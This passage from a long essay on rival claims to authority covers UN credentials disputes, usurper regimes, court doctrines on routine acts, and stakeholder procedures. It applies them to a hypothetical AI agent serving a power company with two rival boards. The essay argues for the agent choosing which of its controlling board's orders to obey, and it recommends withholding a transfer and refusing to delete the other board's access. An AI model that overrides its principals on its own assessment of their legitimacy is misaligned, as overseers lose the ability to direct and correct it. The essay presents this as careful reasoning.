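### Rival delegations at the United Nations

In diplomacy, credentials are not passwords but a letter in which a government names its representatives. If two governments send letters for the same country, the UN General Assembly has to decide whose delegate takes the seat. A Credentials Committee of nine states examines the letters each year and reports to the Assembly, which usually accepts the report without debate. Amirfar, Zamour and Pickard (2022), in *Representation of Member States at the United Nations*, explain that the Committee began as a check on paperwork and has come to choose between governments. (Their law firm has advised a member of Myanmar's ousted government.)

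The UN General Assembly has never adopted a fixed test for choosing between rival governments. In 1950, when two governments claimed China's seat, the UN's lawyers recommended asking whether the new government exercised effective authority and whether most of the population habitually obeyed it. The Assembly considered this and several other criteria, including whether the population generally accepted the government and whether it had followed its own country's rules in coming to power. It resolved instead to consider the question in light of the UN Charter's purposes and principles and "the circumstances of each case". The Republic of China kept the seat until 1971, about 22 years after losing the mainland.

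The UN General Assembly has once rejected a government's credentials because of its unjust conduct. This was South Africa's apartheid government in 1974, and no rival delegation was asking for the seat. The UN's lawyers had advised four years earlier that the Assembly could not use credentials to suspend a member in this way.

**Haiti and Sierra Leone.** Soldiers overthrew Haiti's elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in September 1991 and controlled the country for three years. The Assembly demanded Aristide's return. It also accepted his representative's credentials without objection in 1991, 1992 and 1993, according to an article about Myanmar's seat by the campaigners of The World Is Watching (2021). Sierra Leone's elected president, Ahmed Tejan Kabbah, lost power in May 1997 to the junta that later tried to take over the Sierra Leone Telecommunications account in London. The Assembly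 accepted his government's credentials that year without objection.

Aristide and Kabbah had both won elections, but neither controlled his capital. Foreign troops restored Aristide to office in 1994 and Kabbah in 1998. These are the best examples of legitimacy prevailing over control at the UN, but they come from a period when its most powerful members largely agreed about who should govern.

When the Taliban first took Kabul in 1996, both they and Afghanistan's exiled president, Burhanuddin Rabbani, sent credentials to the UN Credentials Committee. The Committee deferred its decision for four consecutive years, and Rabbani's delegate kept the seat in the meantime. Democratic legitimacy doesn't easily explain this, because Rabbani had never won a popular election and had stayed in office after his agreed term ran out in 1994. The Committee meets in private, publishes no records of its meetings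 and almost never gives reasons, so Amirfar and colleagues have to infer its criteria from its practice. They infer that it presumes continuity from the previous session, while also considering democratic legitimacy and human rights.

Deferring a decision between rival claimants does not have to favour the incumbent. In 1997, rival leaders of Cambodia's government each sent a delegation to the UN, and the Credentials Committee deferred its decision and left the seat empty.

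**Myanmar since 2021.** On February 1, 2021, Myanmar's army overthrew the civilian government, which had won an election three months earlier. Elected politicians who escaped arrest formed the National Unity Government. The country's ambassador to the UN, Kyaw Moe Tun, denounced the coup in the General Assembly on February 26, and the junta dismissed him the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Myanmar government revokes status and seeks action against UN envoy* (2026), the government's stated reason was that he had failed to follow instructions. His position was much like that of an agent who refuses an order because the person giving it has seized the principal's post.

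That December the Committee deferred its decision on both Myanmar and Afghanistan, where the Taliban had returned to power in August. The Committee's chair would not say whether the sitting ambassadors still represented their countries, Nichols reported for Reuters. The Assembly adopted the deferral without a vote, according to UN News' *General Assembly defers decision on Afghanistan and Myanmar seats*. Diplomats of the ousted governments kept both seats. In December 2022 the Committee deferred both decisions again and, according to Dawn, also deferred one on Libya. In 2025 it noted that it had two competing sets of credentials for Myanmar and proposed another deferral. The Assembly agreed by consensus, according to a National Unity Government statement in BNI's *UN General Assembly keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun as Myanmar’s UN representative*.

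In September 2026 Myanmar's military-backed government announced that it had revoked Kyaw Moe Tun's status. It wants to replace him with Aung Thurein, a former colonel. On December 2 the Committee deferred its decision again, and Kyaw Moe Tun kept the seat, according to DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar’s seat at the United Nations* (2026).

In Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026), 191 organisations welcomed this as a clear message that the UN would not recognise or legitimise the junta. They pointed out that the International Court of Justice had ruled on November 19 that Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya through military operations in 2016 and 2017. The ruling is strong evidence about the army's conduct, but the Committee did not say that it relied on the ruling or that the National Unity Government was Myanmar's government. It postponed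 the decision, which in practice gave the campaigners the result they wanted.

The International Court of Justice let the army speak for Myanmar in the genocide case against the country. In February 2022 the National Unity Government tried to appoint its own representative and withdraw Myanmar's preliminary objections to the lawsuit, but the court heard a minister from the military government instead. Its president remarked only that the parties to a case are "States, not particular governments". Amirfar and colleagues write that this was the first time different governments had represented one state before the UN General Assembly and the court during the same session. The Assembly had recommended in 1950 that other UN bodies take its attitude into account, but it gives them very little guidance when it defers a decision on who represents a state.

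**Afghanistan since 2021.** The Taliban control Afghanistan much more firmly than Myanmar's generals control Myanmar. Russia recognised their government in 2025 and was still the only country to have done so by August 2026, according to IANS's *Days after celebrating 5 years of uninterrupted rule in Afghanistan* (2026). About two dozen other countries had de facto diplomatic ties with them. The Washington Institute's *Five Years of Taliban Diplomacy* says the Taliban made these broad gains without significant concessions on issues such as human rights, and counts UN credentials among the few remaining means of pressure on them.

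The Taliban still had no UN seat in August 2026, and *A System Working* (Andisha, 2026) treats this as a success for the UN's procedures. Andisha became an ambassador under the republic that the Taliban overthrew, so he has an interest in that conclusion. The republic's remaining diplomats hold the seat but have no voting rights, as *How the United Nations Can Turn Afghanistan’s Seat Into a Path Forward* (Dostyar) says. Under the Charter, a member that falls two years behind with its dues normally loses its vote, and diplomats without a treasury have no obvious way to pay. *Afghanistan Absent From UN General Assembly Podium for Sixth Consecutive Year* (Rahmati, 2026) reports that their representative, Naseer Ahmad Faiq, did not address the Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, the sixth year in a row that Afghanistan had not spoken there.

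The presumption of continuity has worked against usurpers at the UN because a coup removes the lawful government. An outsider who keeps dealing with that government's ambassador is therefore probably dealing with the better claimant. In the power company's case, however, the incumbent is Board A, which is the usurper if the vote was valid. An agent that copied the UN and deferred the decision in favour of the incumbent would always protect A, even when A was refusing to leave.

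### When the meanings conflict

President Mamadou Tandja of Niger won elections in 1999 and 2004, and the constitution required him to step down in December 2009. He wanted three more years and planned a referendum to get them. He dissolved parliament, and then dissolved the constitutional court after it ruled against the referendum. The vote went ahead in August 2009 despite an opposition boycott, and he stayed in office past the end of his term without facing an election. A coup later brought elections back.

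Tandja had been the lawful president, but only for a fixed term. Anyone who claims authority because they gained it lawfully has to accept the limits that came with it, so his election in 2004 gave him no claim to the presidency in 2010. He could cite the referendum as evidence of consent, but he had removed the judges who could have stopped it, and people who boycott a vote they consider unlawful have not agreed to its result.

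In February 2010 soldiers overthrew Niger's president, Mamadou Tandja. Voters approved a new constitution that October, elections followed, and the soldiers handed power to the winner in April 2011. Their seizure of power was unlawful, and the African Union suspended Niger for it, although it had not done so when Tandja dissolved the constitutional court. The soldiers used power much better than he had, but it would be a mistake to call them legitimate from the first day, because nobody could know then that they would leave. Bainimarama also promised elections after his 2006 coup in Fiji, but did not hold them until 2014. The soldiers in Niger arguably had at most a temporary claim to keep the country running until an election, and that claim grew stronger as they kept to their timetable.

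A lawful claimant can also lose all control, but defeat by a stronger army does not transfer the claimant's right to the victor. After Italy conquered Ethiopia in 1936, some members of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, doubted whether Emperor Haile Selassie still had enough effective authority to send a delegation. The League's credentials committee accepted the delegation's credentials despite this doubt. Haile Selassie returned to his throne in 1941.

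An elected government's right to govern does not last forever. Afghanistan's last elected president, Ashraf Ghani, began a five-year term in 2020, so his term would have ended by now even if the republic had survived. The parliament Myanmar elected in 2020 also had a five-year term. The military-backed authorities have since held an election that campaigners call a sham. If it was a sham, it gave the generals no right to govern, but it did not renew the old parliament's mandate either. Nobody may have a current mandate from the voters, and the National Unity Government's claim may now rest on having held the last one.

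### Questions that have answers

It is hard to investigate whether someone is legitimate in general. An operator, or an agent helping one, can get further by asking about procedure. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, trace the legitimacy of law in democracies to transparent and publicly accountable processes that follow rules the community accepts. A board of directors is not a legislature, but the same features are worth looking for. Three questions cover most of them:

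1. Which rule gave this claimant the post, and does the appointment still run?
2. Was the procedure open, so that the people entitled to take part knew about it, could take part, and could check the count?
3. Can anyone overrule or remove the claimant, and would the claimant comply?

Tandja had a good answer to the first question until December 2009 and none afterwards. He failed the third when he dissolved the court. Niger's soldiers had no answer to the first. They eventually answered the third convincingly by giving up power, but an agent could not have given them credit for that in advance.

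The third question is the most useful when the other two are in dispute. A claimant who turns out to be wrong does much less damage if a court or a vote can still remove them. The answer to the third question also depends partly on what the claimant is doing now, which outsiders can observe.

Suppose the power company has 100 million shares, and holders of 80 million voted at Monday's meeting. An independent scrutineer counted 46.4 million votes (58%) for replacing Board A with Board B and 33.6 million against. The company's rules require a simple majority of the votes cast and 14 days' notice to every shareholder. Holders of another 15 million shares received no notice and did not vote.

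| Question | Board A | Board B |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule gave it the post? | Last year's annual election, unless Monday's vote ended the appointment | The rule on removing and electing directors, if Monday's vote was valid |
| Was the procedure open? | Yes, and nobody disputes last year's election | The count was independent, but some shareholders had no notice |
| Can anyone overrule or remove it? | A says it will obey a court, but it wants to send $25 million abroad now | B says it will obey a court and has offered to hold a second vote |

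These answers show that B's claim has some basis and that A cannot rely on last year's election alone. They narrow the dispute to the missing notices. They also give some reason to worry about A, because money that has gone abroad may be out of the court's reach, and A's promise to obey a later ruling is less reassuring if A has already made that ruling hard to carry out.

But the table does not show which board is legitimate. B would have lost only if more than 13.9 million of the 15 million missing shares (about 93%) had been voted against it, so it would probably have won anyway. Even so, if the law puts the shareholders' right to take part ahead of the likely result, a vote that left some of them out may be invalid. Under British company law, unless the company's own rules differ, an accidental failure to notify a few shareholders does not invalidate the notice, so the answer would depend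 on whether the failure was an accident.

It might also matter who made the mistake. If Board A's staff sent the notices and missed the 15 million shares, A would be trying to stay in office because of its own error, or perhaps its own trick. If B's supporters called the meeting and skipped shareholders they expected to vote against them, the 58% is much less impressive.

B's better answer to the third question does not show that B is the rightful board. A group that lost a vote could also promise to obey the courts, and it would have good reason to offer a second vote because it has nothing to lose from one. Rightful boards are sometimes stubborn, and A may have a contract that requires it to pay the $25 million this week.

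An AI agent could read the company's rules, the notice and the scrutineer's count in seconds and do the arithmetic correctly, but it could not tell from those documents why 15 million shares were missing from the mailing list. Someone would have to question the people who prepared the list, and the emails that might contradict them are on servers that Board A controls.

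## Ordinary business under a disputed authority

The power company's staff are due their wages on Friday, probably before anyone knows why 15 million shares were missing from the mailing list. The agent may be able to pay them anyway. Courts have often upheld some acts of a regime while denying that it had any right to govern. They consider the kind of act as well as who ordered it, so a marriage under an unlawful government can be valid even though the government's war contracts are void.

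### Texas after the Civil War

In 1850 the United States agreed to give Texas $10 million in bonds to settle claims about its boundary. Under Texas law, nobody could use one of these bonds until the governor had endorsed it. After Texas joined the Confederacy, its legislature repealed that rule and set up a military board to pay for the war with the bonds. In January 1865 the board agreed to sell 211 of them, at $1,000 each, to two men named White and Chiles in exchange for medicines and cotton cards, the wire brushes used to prepare cotton for spinning. After the war, the state's new government sued to recover the bonds.

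In *Texas v. White* (1869), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Texas's wartime legislature had never been lawful. But it had been the state's only actual government, and the Court did not treat all its acts as void. Acts "necessary to peace and good order among citizens" were generally valid, such as those that protected marriages, governed inheritance and the transfer of property, or provided remedies for injuries. Acts that supported the rebellion or aimed to defeat citizens' just rights were generally void.

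The sale of the bonds failed this test. Some of the defendants argued that medicines and cotton cards were innocent goods. The court answered that the board's main purpose was to wage war, and that the legislature had dropped the endorsement to hide from buyers that a rebel government had sold the bonds. Justice Grier dissented, complaining that Texas was in effect pleading insanity to escape contracts with its own citizens for things like food, clothing and medicines. He had a point about the medicines, because sick Texans needed them whoever was in charge. Paying for them with the state's savings is harder to defend, because the legislature had removed the safeguard on those savings.

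The defendants also denied that the lawyers suing for Texas had authority to do so. Three successive governors had approved the lawsuit. The president had appointed one, voters had elected the next, and a military commander had appointed the last. Because all three agreed, the court did not investigate whether any of them held office lawfully. If Boards A and B both approve Friday's payroll, the agent doesn't need to choose between them either.

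### Namibia's public registers

South Africa governed Namibia, then called South West Africa, under a mandate from the League of Nations. The UN General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, but South Africa stayed. In 1970 the Security Council declared South Africa's presence illegal and its acts on Namibia's behalf invalid.

The International Court of Justice (1971) advised that UN members must not make treaties with South Africa about Namibia, send consuls there, or have economic dealings that "may entrench its authority". It made an exception for acts such as registering births, deaths and marriages, because ignoring them would only harm the inhabitants. For the same reason, states could not simply stop applying humanitarian treaties.

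The court had no doubt that South Africa was in the wrong, and South Africa was still in power. The exception therefore does not depend on uncertainty about who is entitled to govern. Even an agent that knew Board A was a usurper would have good reason to pay the staff.

Paying the wages need not imply that A is the rightful board. The International Court of Justice told states that kept diplomatic relations with South Africa to make clear that they did not recognise its authority over Namibia. The agent could similarly record that it paid the wages because the company owed them, so that A could not later cite the payment as evidence that others had accepted its authority.

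### The lawyers for Carl Zeiss

The Carl Zeiss foundation in Jena, East Germany, sued in London to stop its rivals from selling optical instruments under the Zeiss name. The defendants, who included a West German body that also called itself the Carl Zeiss foundation, replied that nobody with authority over the Jena foundation had approved the lawsuit. The foundation's charter gave ultimate control to the government department responsible for the University of Jena. By the 1950s the Council of Gera, a body created under an East German law, claimed that role. But Britain did not recognise East Germany, so the Court of Appeal treated the law as void and ruled for the defendants.

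The House of Lords reversed that decision in *Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung v Rayner & Keeler Ltd and Others* (1966). The Foreign Office had certified that Britain recognised the Soviet Union as entitled to govern that part of Germany. The Lords therefore treated the East German government as a subordinate body through which the Soviets ruled. This was an artificial description of a government that claimed to be independent, but it let the Lords give effect to East German acts without contradicting the certificate.

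Lord Reid also worried about the consequences of treating every East German act as void. According to the extracts in *Das Urteil des House of Lords in Sachen Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung v. Rayner* (1966), no company formed under the new laws could have sued or been sued in England, and English courts would have had to treat the children of many East German marriages as illegitimate. Lord Wilberforce noted that American judges had suggested an exception for private rights, everyday events and routine administration. He thought English courts might adopt it one day, but he left the question open because the Soviet Union's authority was enough to decide the case.

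### Necessity in Rhodesia

On November 11, 1965, Ian Smith's government in Rhodesia, a British colony, declared independence. The Governor announced the same day that Smith and his ministers no longer held office. He told the public, including judges, police and civil servants, to carry on with their normal tasks but do nothing that would further the rebels' aims. A week later, Britain suspended the colony's legislature and declared void any law made in defiance of the suspension.

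Daniel Madzimbamuto was already in detention without trial. The emergency powers that authorised it were lawful when he was arrested, but they expired in February 1966 and Smith's regime issued new ones. His wife challenged the detention in *Madzimbamuto v Lardner-Burke*. The trial judges held that the regime was unlawful but that necessity required them to uphold its emergency regulations, because no other government was functioning.

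The case reached the Privy Council in London, which ruled in her favour by four to one in July 1968. The majority accepted that people might sometimes be entitled to follow a usurper's laws to preserve order, but held that no such principle could override the British Parliament. Parliament had taken back the power to make Rhodesia's laws, so any law made in Rhodesia after that was void, however necessary. But none of the 38 orders affecting Rhodesia that Britain had issued since 1965 used its new power to make laws for the colony's peace, order and good government.

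Lord Pearce dissented. He adopted conditions much like those that the Rhodesian judge Fieldsend had proposed, and would have upheld an unlawful regime's act if:

- the ordinary running of the state reasonably required it;
- it did not impair citizens' rights under the lawful constitution;
- it neither aimed to help the usurpation nor directly did so, and did not conflict with the lawful sovereign's policy.

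Pearce relied partly on the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who argued in the seventeenth century that a rightful ruler would rather have people obey a usurper for the time being than see the laws and courts collapse. A judge who upholds one of the usurper's routine acts is then following the rightful ruler's presumed wishes. Pearce thought the Governor's message made those wishes clear. He also rejected the argument that there was no necessity because Smith could end the crisis by giving in, pointing out that an invading army can likewise end a crisis by going home.

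The regime had stopped recognising the Privy Council's jurisdiction and sent nobody to argue its side, according to *The Privy Council and the Gentle Revolution*. A footnote in the Privy Council report says the Rhodesian court responded that the ruling made it impossible for judges to continue under the old constitution, that their leaving might cause chaos, and that they could stay only by treating Smith's government as lawful. Pearce's approach would have let the judges enforce a tax bill or register a company without treating the government as lawful.

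The majority's ruling is also hard to apply to the power company. The Privy Council knew that Parliament was the rightful authority, so it could put Parliament's orders above necessity. If Board B told the agent to stop the payroll in order to pressure A, the agent would not know whether B had the right to give that order.

### Officials with invalid appointments

The de facto officer doctrine protects people who deal with an official whose appointment later proves invalid. The official's acts remain valid if they had colour of title, meaning they plausibly appeared to hold the post lawfully. Someone who appears before a judge cannot reasonably be expected to check the judge's appointment first.

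Auburn's *De Facto Officials and "Usurpers"* describes a New Zealand prisoner who argued that his conviction was void because the Privy Council had ruled his judge's appointment invalid. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 1893, but its judges indicated that the doctrine would not protect the acts of a "mere usurper". On that view, the doctrine would cover Board A but not a gang that had stolen the administrator password.

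Courts disagreed about how to apply the doctrine to Rhodesia. In *Adams v Adams* (1970), an English court refused to recognise a divorce because the judge who granted it had taken office after the declaration of independence. A year later, in *Bilang v Rigg*, a New Zealand court accepted a Rhodesian official's grant of authority to administer a dead person's estate, although Smith's justice minister had appointed the official. Auburn points out that the minister seems to have been a usurper, so the doctrine should not have applied. He suggests that New Zealand could reach the same result through the rules on unrecognised foreign governments. The New Zealand result seems better than the English one, because a couple who divorce do nothing to keep a regime in power.

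The outcomes of recent American cases also depended on who else took part. In *United States of America v. Letitia A. James* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia dismissed an indictment because Lindsey Halligan, the only prosecutor who presented it to the grand jury, had an invalid appointment as interim US attorney. The government had argued that Halligan was at least a de facto officer, and had also relied on the attorney general's later approval of her work. Reason (2025) reports that in the parallel case against James Comey, the judge answered that accepting such approval would let the government send "any private citizen off the street" to seek an indictment and approve it afterwards.

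Courts in New Jersey also found Alina Habba's appointment as US attorney invalid but did not dismiss her office's cases, which career prosecutors had handled, according to the ABA Journal's *Appeals court rules Trump prosecutor appointment violates law*. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the trial judge let two indictments stand but barred Habba from any role in them. The law is not fully settled. In August 2026 an appeals court ruled that another US attorney had been serving unlawfully when he issued subpoenas, and that his investigations could not go forward (Hausmann, 2026). The government has asked the Supreme Court to review the decision.

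The power company's payroll clerks are in the same position as the career prosecutors, because they prepare the wages under authority that neither board disputes. The $25 million transfer, however, depends entirely on Board A's order.

### Conditions for routine acts

These courts relied on different legal grounds, and some only discussed routine acts without having to rule on them. But the acts they were most willing to uphold served the people being governed, would have been done under any government, and did not entrench the usurper. Each condition has borderline cases.

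**Serving the governed.** The Texan medicines would have helped sick people, but the state paid for them with bonds it held in reserve. A useful purchase can therefore be part of a bad transaction. If Board A wanted to buy spare parts by signing over a power station, the agent should consider the loss of the station as well as the need for the parts.

**Acts that any government would do.** Pearce would have upheld Madzimbamuto's detention, partly because a lawful government would probably have ordered it too. He may have been right, because earlier governments had detained or restricted Madzimbamuto at various times since 1959. But keeping someone in prison without trial requires a fresh decision, and a lawful minister might have released him. Paying wages that staff have already earned requires no such decision. The condition is therefore more reliable when the act follows from an existing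 duty than when it depends on someone's judgement.

**Not entrenching the usurper.** Taxes pay for hospitals and police, and the police may arrest the regime's opponents as well as burglars. Even a tax reserved for hospitals frees other money for police. Pearce accepted that "every tax paid" helps a government in some sense, but he wanted courts to apply common sense and "a reasonable margin of tolerance".

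That margin varies. The International Court of Justice told states to avoid dealings that "may" entrench South Africa's authority over Namibia, which could rule out paying it an ordinary tax on business there. Pearce objected only to direct help. In *Baldy v Hunter* (1898), which he quoted, the US Supreme Court excused ordinary dealings that had indirectly helped the Confederacy, unless someone proved an actual intent to help it. The difference makes sense because foreign governments can usually do business elsewhere, while residents still have to pay their taxes and run their shops.

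A tax at the rate in force before the coup should qualify as ordinary business, but a special levy to expand the secret police or a demand for five years' tax in advance should not. The demand for advance tax would resemble the advance payment of four years' salary that Tinoco's brother collected before the regime fell.

### The power company's four orders

Suppose the company burns $2 million of coal a week, and Board A gives the agent four orders.

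| Order | Does it serve the company and its customers? | Would either board do it? | Does it entrench Board A? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Friday's $3 million payroll | Yes | Yes, because the company owes it | Only indirectly | Pay |
| Buy next week's coal for $2 million | Yes | Yes, because the power stations need it | Only indirectly | Buy |
| Send $25 million abroad | Unknown | No, because B opposes it | Possibly | Do not send for now |
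| Delete Board B's access | No | No | Yes, directly | Refuse |

The payroll and the coal together cost $5 million, an eighth of the company's cash, so the agent can keep the company running for the week without spending most of the disputed money.

The agent still has to check the details of routine transactions. The payroll should follow the list of staff and salaries from before Monday's vote. If A adds a $200,000 bonus for its own directors on Tuesday, including it in the payroll file doesn't make it ordinary wages. The coal should come from the usual supplier at about the market price. A ten-year supply contract would also keep the power stations running, but it would bind the company long after the dispute was over. If A and B want different suppliers, the agent can stay with the one the company used before the vote.

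The $25 million transfer might become routine if A produced a genuine contract, signed months before the vote, that required the company to pay this week. Unless A does, the agent should leave the money where it is, much as courts freeze contested assets while they decide who owns them.

Deleting B's access is different because no business need justifies it. If A is the rightful board, it can wait a few days for a court to order the deletion. If B is the rightful board, the deletion would lock out the company's real directors and stop them from warning the agent about A's orders. The agent should give B the same answer if B asks it to delete A's access. A stolen password is a reasonable exception, but the agent should then replace that director's password rather than remove the director.

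### How routine service helps a usurper

The main objection is that ordinary services keep a usurper in power. Board A needs paid staff and working power stations as much as the customers do. If the agent provides both, A can stay in the building for months, and its opponents lose the leverage they would have if the company needed their cooperation to run. Rhodesia's courts, police and civil service kept working after 1965, and Smith stayed in power until 1979.

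But withdrawing services usually hurts other people first. Smith's ministers could have found doctors and fuel more easily than most Rhodesians, and A's directors can probably manage without this month's pay more easily than the company's clerks. Britain evidently made the same judgement when the Governor told people to carry on with their normal tasks. It relied on sanctions and other pressure to end the rebellion rather than a breakdown of daily life. Refusing to delete B's access or send the $25 million also puts pressure on A, without cutting off anyone's wages or electricity.

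This reply is convincing for a week or two. It is weaker over a longer period if the agent does all the routine work, because no staff are then in a position to refuse when A goes too far.

Board A could also disguise unusual orders as routine ones. It might split the $25 million into 25 payments of $1 million, each made to look like payment of an ordinary supplier's bill. The agent should compare total spending with a normal month's and check whether any new suppliers are connected to Board A.

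What counts as routine also changes over time. After a week, the agent can still follow the payroll list and supply contracts from before the vote. After a year, A will have hired some of the staff, chosen many of the suppliers and set the wages, so carrying on as usual would mean following A's arrangements.

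## Holding still while the claim is decided

The agent can leave Board A's $25 million in the account for a few days, but a longer delay could lead to a lawsuit. If Board A is the rightful board, the company may have lost a deal because nobody carried out the board's order. If Board B is, anyone who helped Board A move the money may have to replace it. A holder that does not want the money for itself can seek relief from a court.

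### Handing the dispute to a court

A stakeholder holds property that it does not claim and faces conflicting demands for it. In England it can ask a court whom to pay, a procedure that English lawyers used to call interpleader and American lawyers still do.

The rules, which the Ministry of Justice publishes, cover a "stakeholder", meaning anyone who owes money or holds goods that two or more people claim or seem likely to claim. The stakeholder must state that it claims nothing except its charges and costs, that it is not colluding with any claimant, and that it will pay the money into court or do whatever else the court directs. It sends this statement to every claimant it knows of, and they have 14 days to say what they want and why. The court can decide immediately or order a trial between the claimants. It can also order a sale in the meantime, which is useful for goods that spoil,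 like the Somali rice.

A stakeholder need not hold back everything. In *Stephenson Harwood LLP v Medien Patentverwaltung AG*, a law firm received settlement money for a client, and a man named Kagan claimed some of it. The firm set aside $570,000. When both sides threatened to sue, it asked the court for directions.

The claims do not have to be strong. In 2013 Hinduja Banque, a Swiss bank, deposited about $31 million with the Bank of Baroda as agent for a company called Amas. When the last $11 million fell due in 2024, both the agent and its principal claimed it. Everyone agreed that the money had to reach Amas eventually, but Amas said a rift in the Hinduja family had put it and its agent on opposite sides. In July 2025 the Commercial Court let Baroda pay the money into court and leave the two to argue over it. It was enough that both sides had arguable claims, according to *Commercial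 Court allows US$11m stakeholder application in banking dispute* (2025), a note from Brick Court Chambers, where Amas's barrister practises.

The power company's bank could use this procedure for the $40 million it owes the company, but the AI agent could not, because it isn't a legal person and owes nobody a debt. And the agent can hardly promise not to collude as long as Board A can rewrite its instructions. The most it can do is leave the money in the account and, if its permissions allow, tell the bank about the dispute.

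If someone has to manage the property as well as keep it safe, a court can appoint a receiver, an independent person who takes charge of it until the dispute ends.

### Venezuela's cash and gold

After receiving conflicting instructions about the $120 million it owed Venezuela's central bank, Deutsche Bank applied to the court in London on May 13, 2019 to have receivers appointed. The court appointed them, and Deutsche Bank paid them the money. According to the UK Supreme Court, they hold it for the central bank, so the payment did not favour either of the central bank's rival boards. Deutsche Bank had also begun an arbitration against the central bank, but it stopped because nobody could say who should represent the central bank.

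The Bank of England was slower to go to court. It had refused to release Venezuela's gold since early 2019, but applied only after one of the claimants sued it. On May 14, 2020, the Maduro Board filed a claim in the name of Venezuela's central bank, alleging that the Bank of England had broken its contract by not accepting the board's instructions. The board asked for an urgent hearing because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Five days later the Bank of England filed a stakeholder application over the gold, then worth about $1.95 billion. Both boards claimed to be the same customer, so Mr Justice Teare made the members of each board claimants. He also halted the lawsuit against the Bank of England.

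That protected the Bank of England, but neither board got the gold. Teare gave his first ruling in July 2020, a week after a four-day hearing. Another three years of appeals followed, first over whom Britain recognised and then over the Venezuelan court judgments. They ended with the case back in the Commercial Court, eight weeks after the World Health Organization declared an end to the Covid-19 emergency.

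In June 2026 two earthquakes struck Venezuela. By July 9 the death toll was 3,811, and Delcy Rodríguez, the acting president, had written to King Charles asking for $1.95bn of gold held in London (Lopez, 2026, *Venezuela Asks Britain for $1.95bn of Gold Buried Under London*). In August, after two weeks of US-brokered talks, her government and the opposition agreed to seek the gold jointly. Euronews reported that both sides wanted it to pay for reconstruction.

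In September the Financial Times reported that the two sides were close to a deal to move the gold to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Under the terms described in *Venezuela seeks to transfer disputed UK gold reserves to New York*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, Rodríguez's government would gain legal control of the gold but could not sell it immediately. It could borrow against the gold to raise money for rebuilding, although a lender could presumably take the gold if the government failed to repay.

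The Bank of England replied that it could not act until the parties went to court and obtained a ruling on who had authority over the account. On October 28 Rodríguez demanded the gold's return and called its retention "the theft of our gold", according to Jamaica Observer's *Venezuelan leader demands Bank of England return gold* (2026). De La Cruz (2026) reported for Venezuelan state radio, in *Venezuela demands to the Bank of England the return of gold reserves*, that Rodríguez had told her foreign ministry and attorney general to begin the necessary procedures.

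In December Chris Elmore became the first British minister to visit Venezuela in 16 years, and his hosts raised the gold with him. Britain still says that it is not a party to the case and that the gold's release depends solely on the courts, according to La República's *Ministro británico afirma que el oro de Venezuela depositado en el Banco* (2026). The British embassy said the Bank of England needed a new order that "clearly establishes who has legal authority" over the reserves, according to MercoPress' *Venezuela presses London over gold held at the Bank of England* (2026). The Bank still had no such order as of December 8, 2026, more than seven years after Deutsche Bank first went to court.

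The Bank of England's caution is understandable even though the rivals now agree. Politicians made the August agreement, but the court case is between two boards, so the Bank could still face a claim if it paid out because of an announcement alone. If the agreement holds, the two sides could do a lot to shorten the remaining delay by jointly asking the court for an order, because courts seldom refuse an order that every party requests.

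Whether the assets were held as gold or cash also mattered. *Venezuela Gold Doubles in Value in London* (Martinez, 2026) put the gold at roughly $4 billion in October, about twice the English court's 2022 figure. Venezuelans could not use the gold during two emergencies, but it did not lose its value. The receivers held cash, which does not gain value when the gold price rises.

### Delaware's status quo orders

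A company is harder to freeze than a bank account, because it has to keep operating while a judge decides who runs it. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, has a fast procedure for such disputes under Section 225 of its corporation law. While the Court of Chancery considers the case, it usually issues a status quo order, which identifies who may manage the company for now and limits what they may do.

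Under the test Vice Chancellor Noble (2014) set out in *Salamone v. Gorman*, whoever asks for the order must show that it will prevent imminent and irreparable harm, that they are reasonably likely to win the case, and that they would suffer more without the order than their opponents would with it.

The case concerned Westech Capital, whose board had split into two pairs of directors, one led by John Gorman, the majority shareholder. Gorman used his votes to change the bylaws, dismiss Gary Salamone as chief executive, and take the job himself. He then gave his old board seat to an ally, which would have given him control of the board. Salamone and others sued, and warned that Gorman would loot the company and destroy its records.

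Noble considered the looting claim speculative and pointed out that Westech could copy its records. But he found that uncertainty about which board was legitimate would itself do irreparable harm. If Gorman's board ran the company and later lost the case, people would have been dealing with directors who had no right to act. A week after the parties submitted the question, Noble granted an order to preserve what he called "the current limited inaction".

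Such an order can be narrow. In *Numoda Corporation v. Numoda Technologies, Inc*, Noble (2014) ruled in a family dispute over a company that held intellectual property. He thought the existing directors were unlikely to do serious damage, and he did not want to regulate a business whose effective control had not changed since 2006. He therefore mainly limited acts outside the ordinary course of business, and specifically mentioned sales of the intellectual property. The order also covered anything the company had transferred to a related business in the previous twelve months.

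An order like this would suit the power company, because it would let routine payments continue but stop the $25 million transfer. The twelve-month rule would help if Board A had seen the vote coming and moved money to an affiliate beforehand.

If the company were a Delaware corporation, Board B would have a good chance of getting the order. Money sent abroad may be impossible to recover, and an independent count of 58% suggests a reasonable likelihood of success despite the missing notices. The third part of the test depends on how much a delay would harm the company.

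### Obeying or waiting

Until a court acts, someone still has to decide whether the agent obeys. Let p be the probability that Board A is entitled to give the order, L the loss if the agent obeys and A was not entitled, and D the cost of waiting for a ruling. Obeying has an expected loss of (1 − p)L, so it is the better choice only if that is less than D. In other words:

p > 1 − D/L

Suppose the $25 million could not be recovered, and waiting two weeks for a court ruling would cost the company $0.4 million in penalties. D/L is then 1.6%, so the agent should obey only if p is above 98.4%. If p is 60%, obeying has an expected loss of $10 million, 25 times the cost of waiting.

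For the payroll, L is only the amount that a rightful Board B would not have paid, because the company owes the wages whichever board is right. Suppose that amount is $60,000 of questionable overtime, and late wages would cost the company $0.5 million in penalties and resignations. Waiting would then cost more than the company could lose by paying, so the agent should pay even if A is certainly a usurper. If the agent mistakenly used the full $3 million as L, the formula would require p to be above 83.3%, and an agent that put A's chances at 60% would leave the staff unpaid.

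Here are the results for several orders, using invented figures in millions of dollars:

| Order from Board A | Loss if A is not entitled (L) | Cost of waiting (D) | Obey if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send $25 million abroad | 25 | 0.4 | 98.4% |
| The same, if a court could recover $15 million | 10 | 0.4 | 96% |
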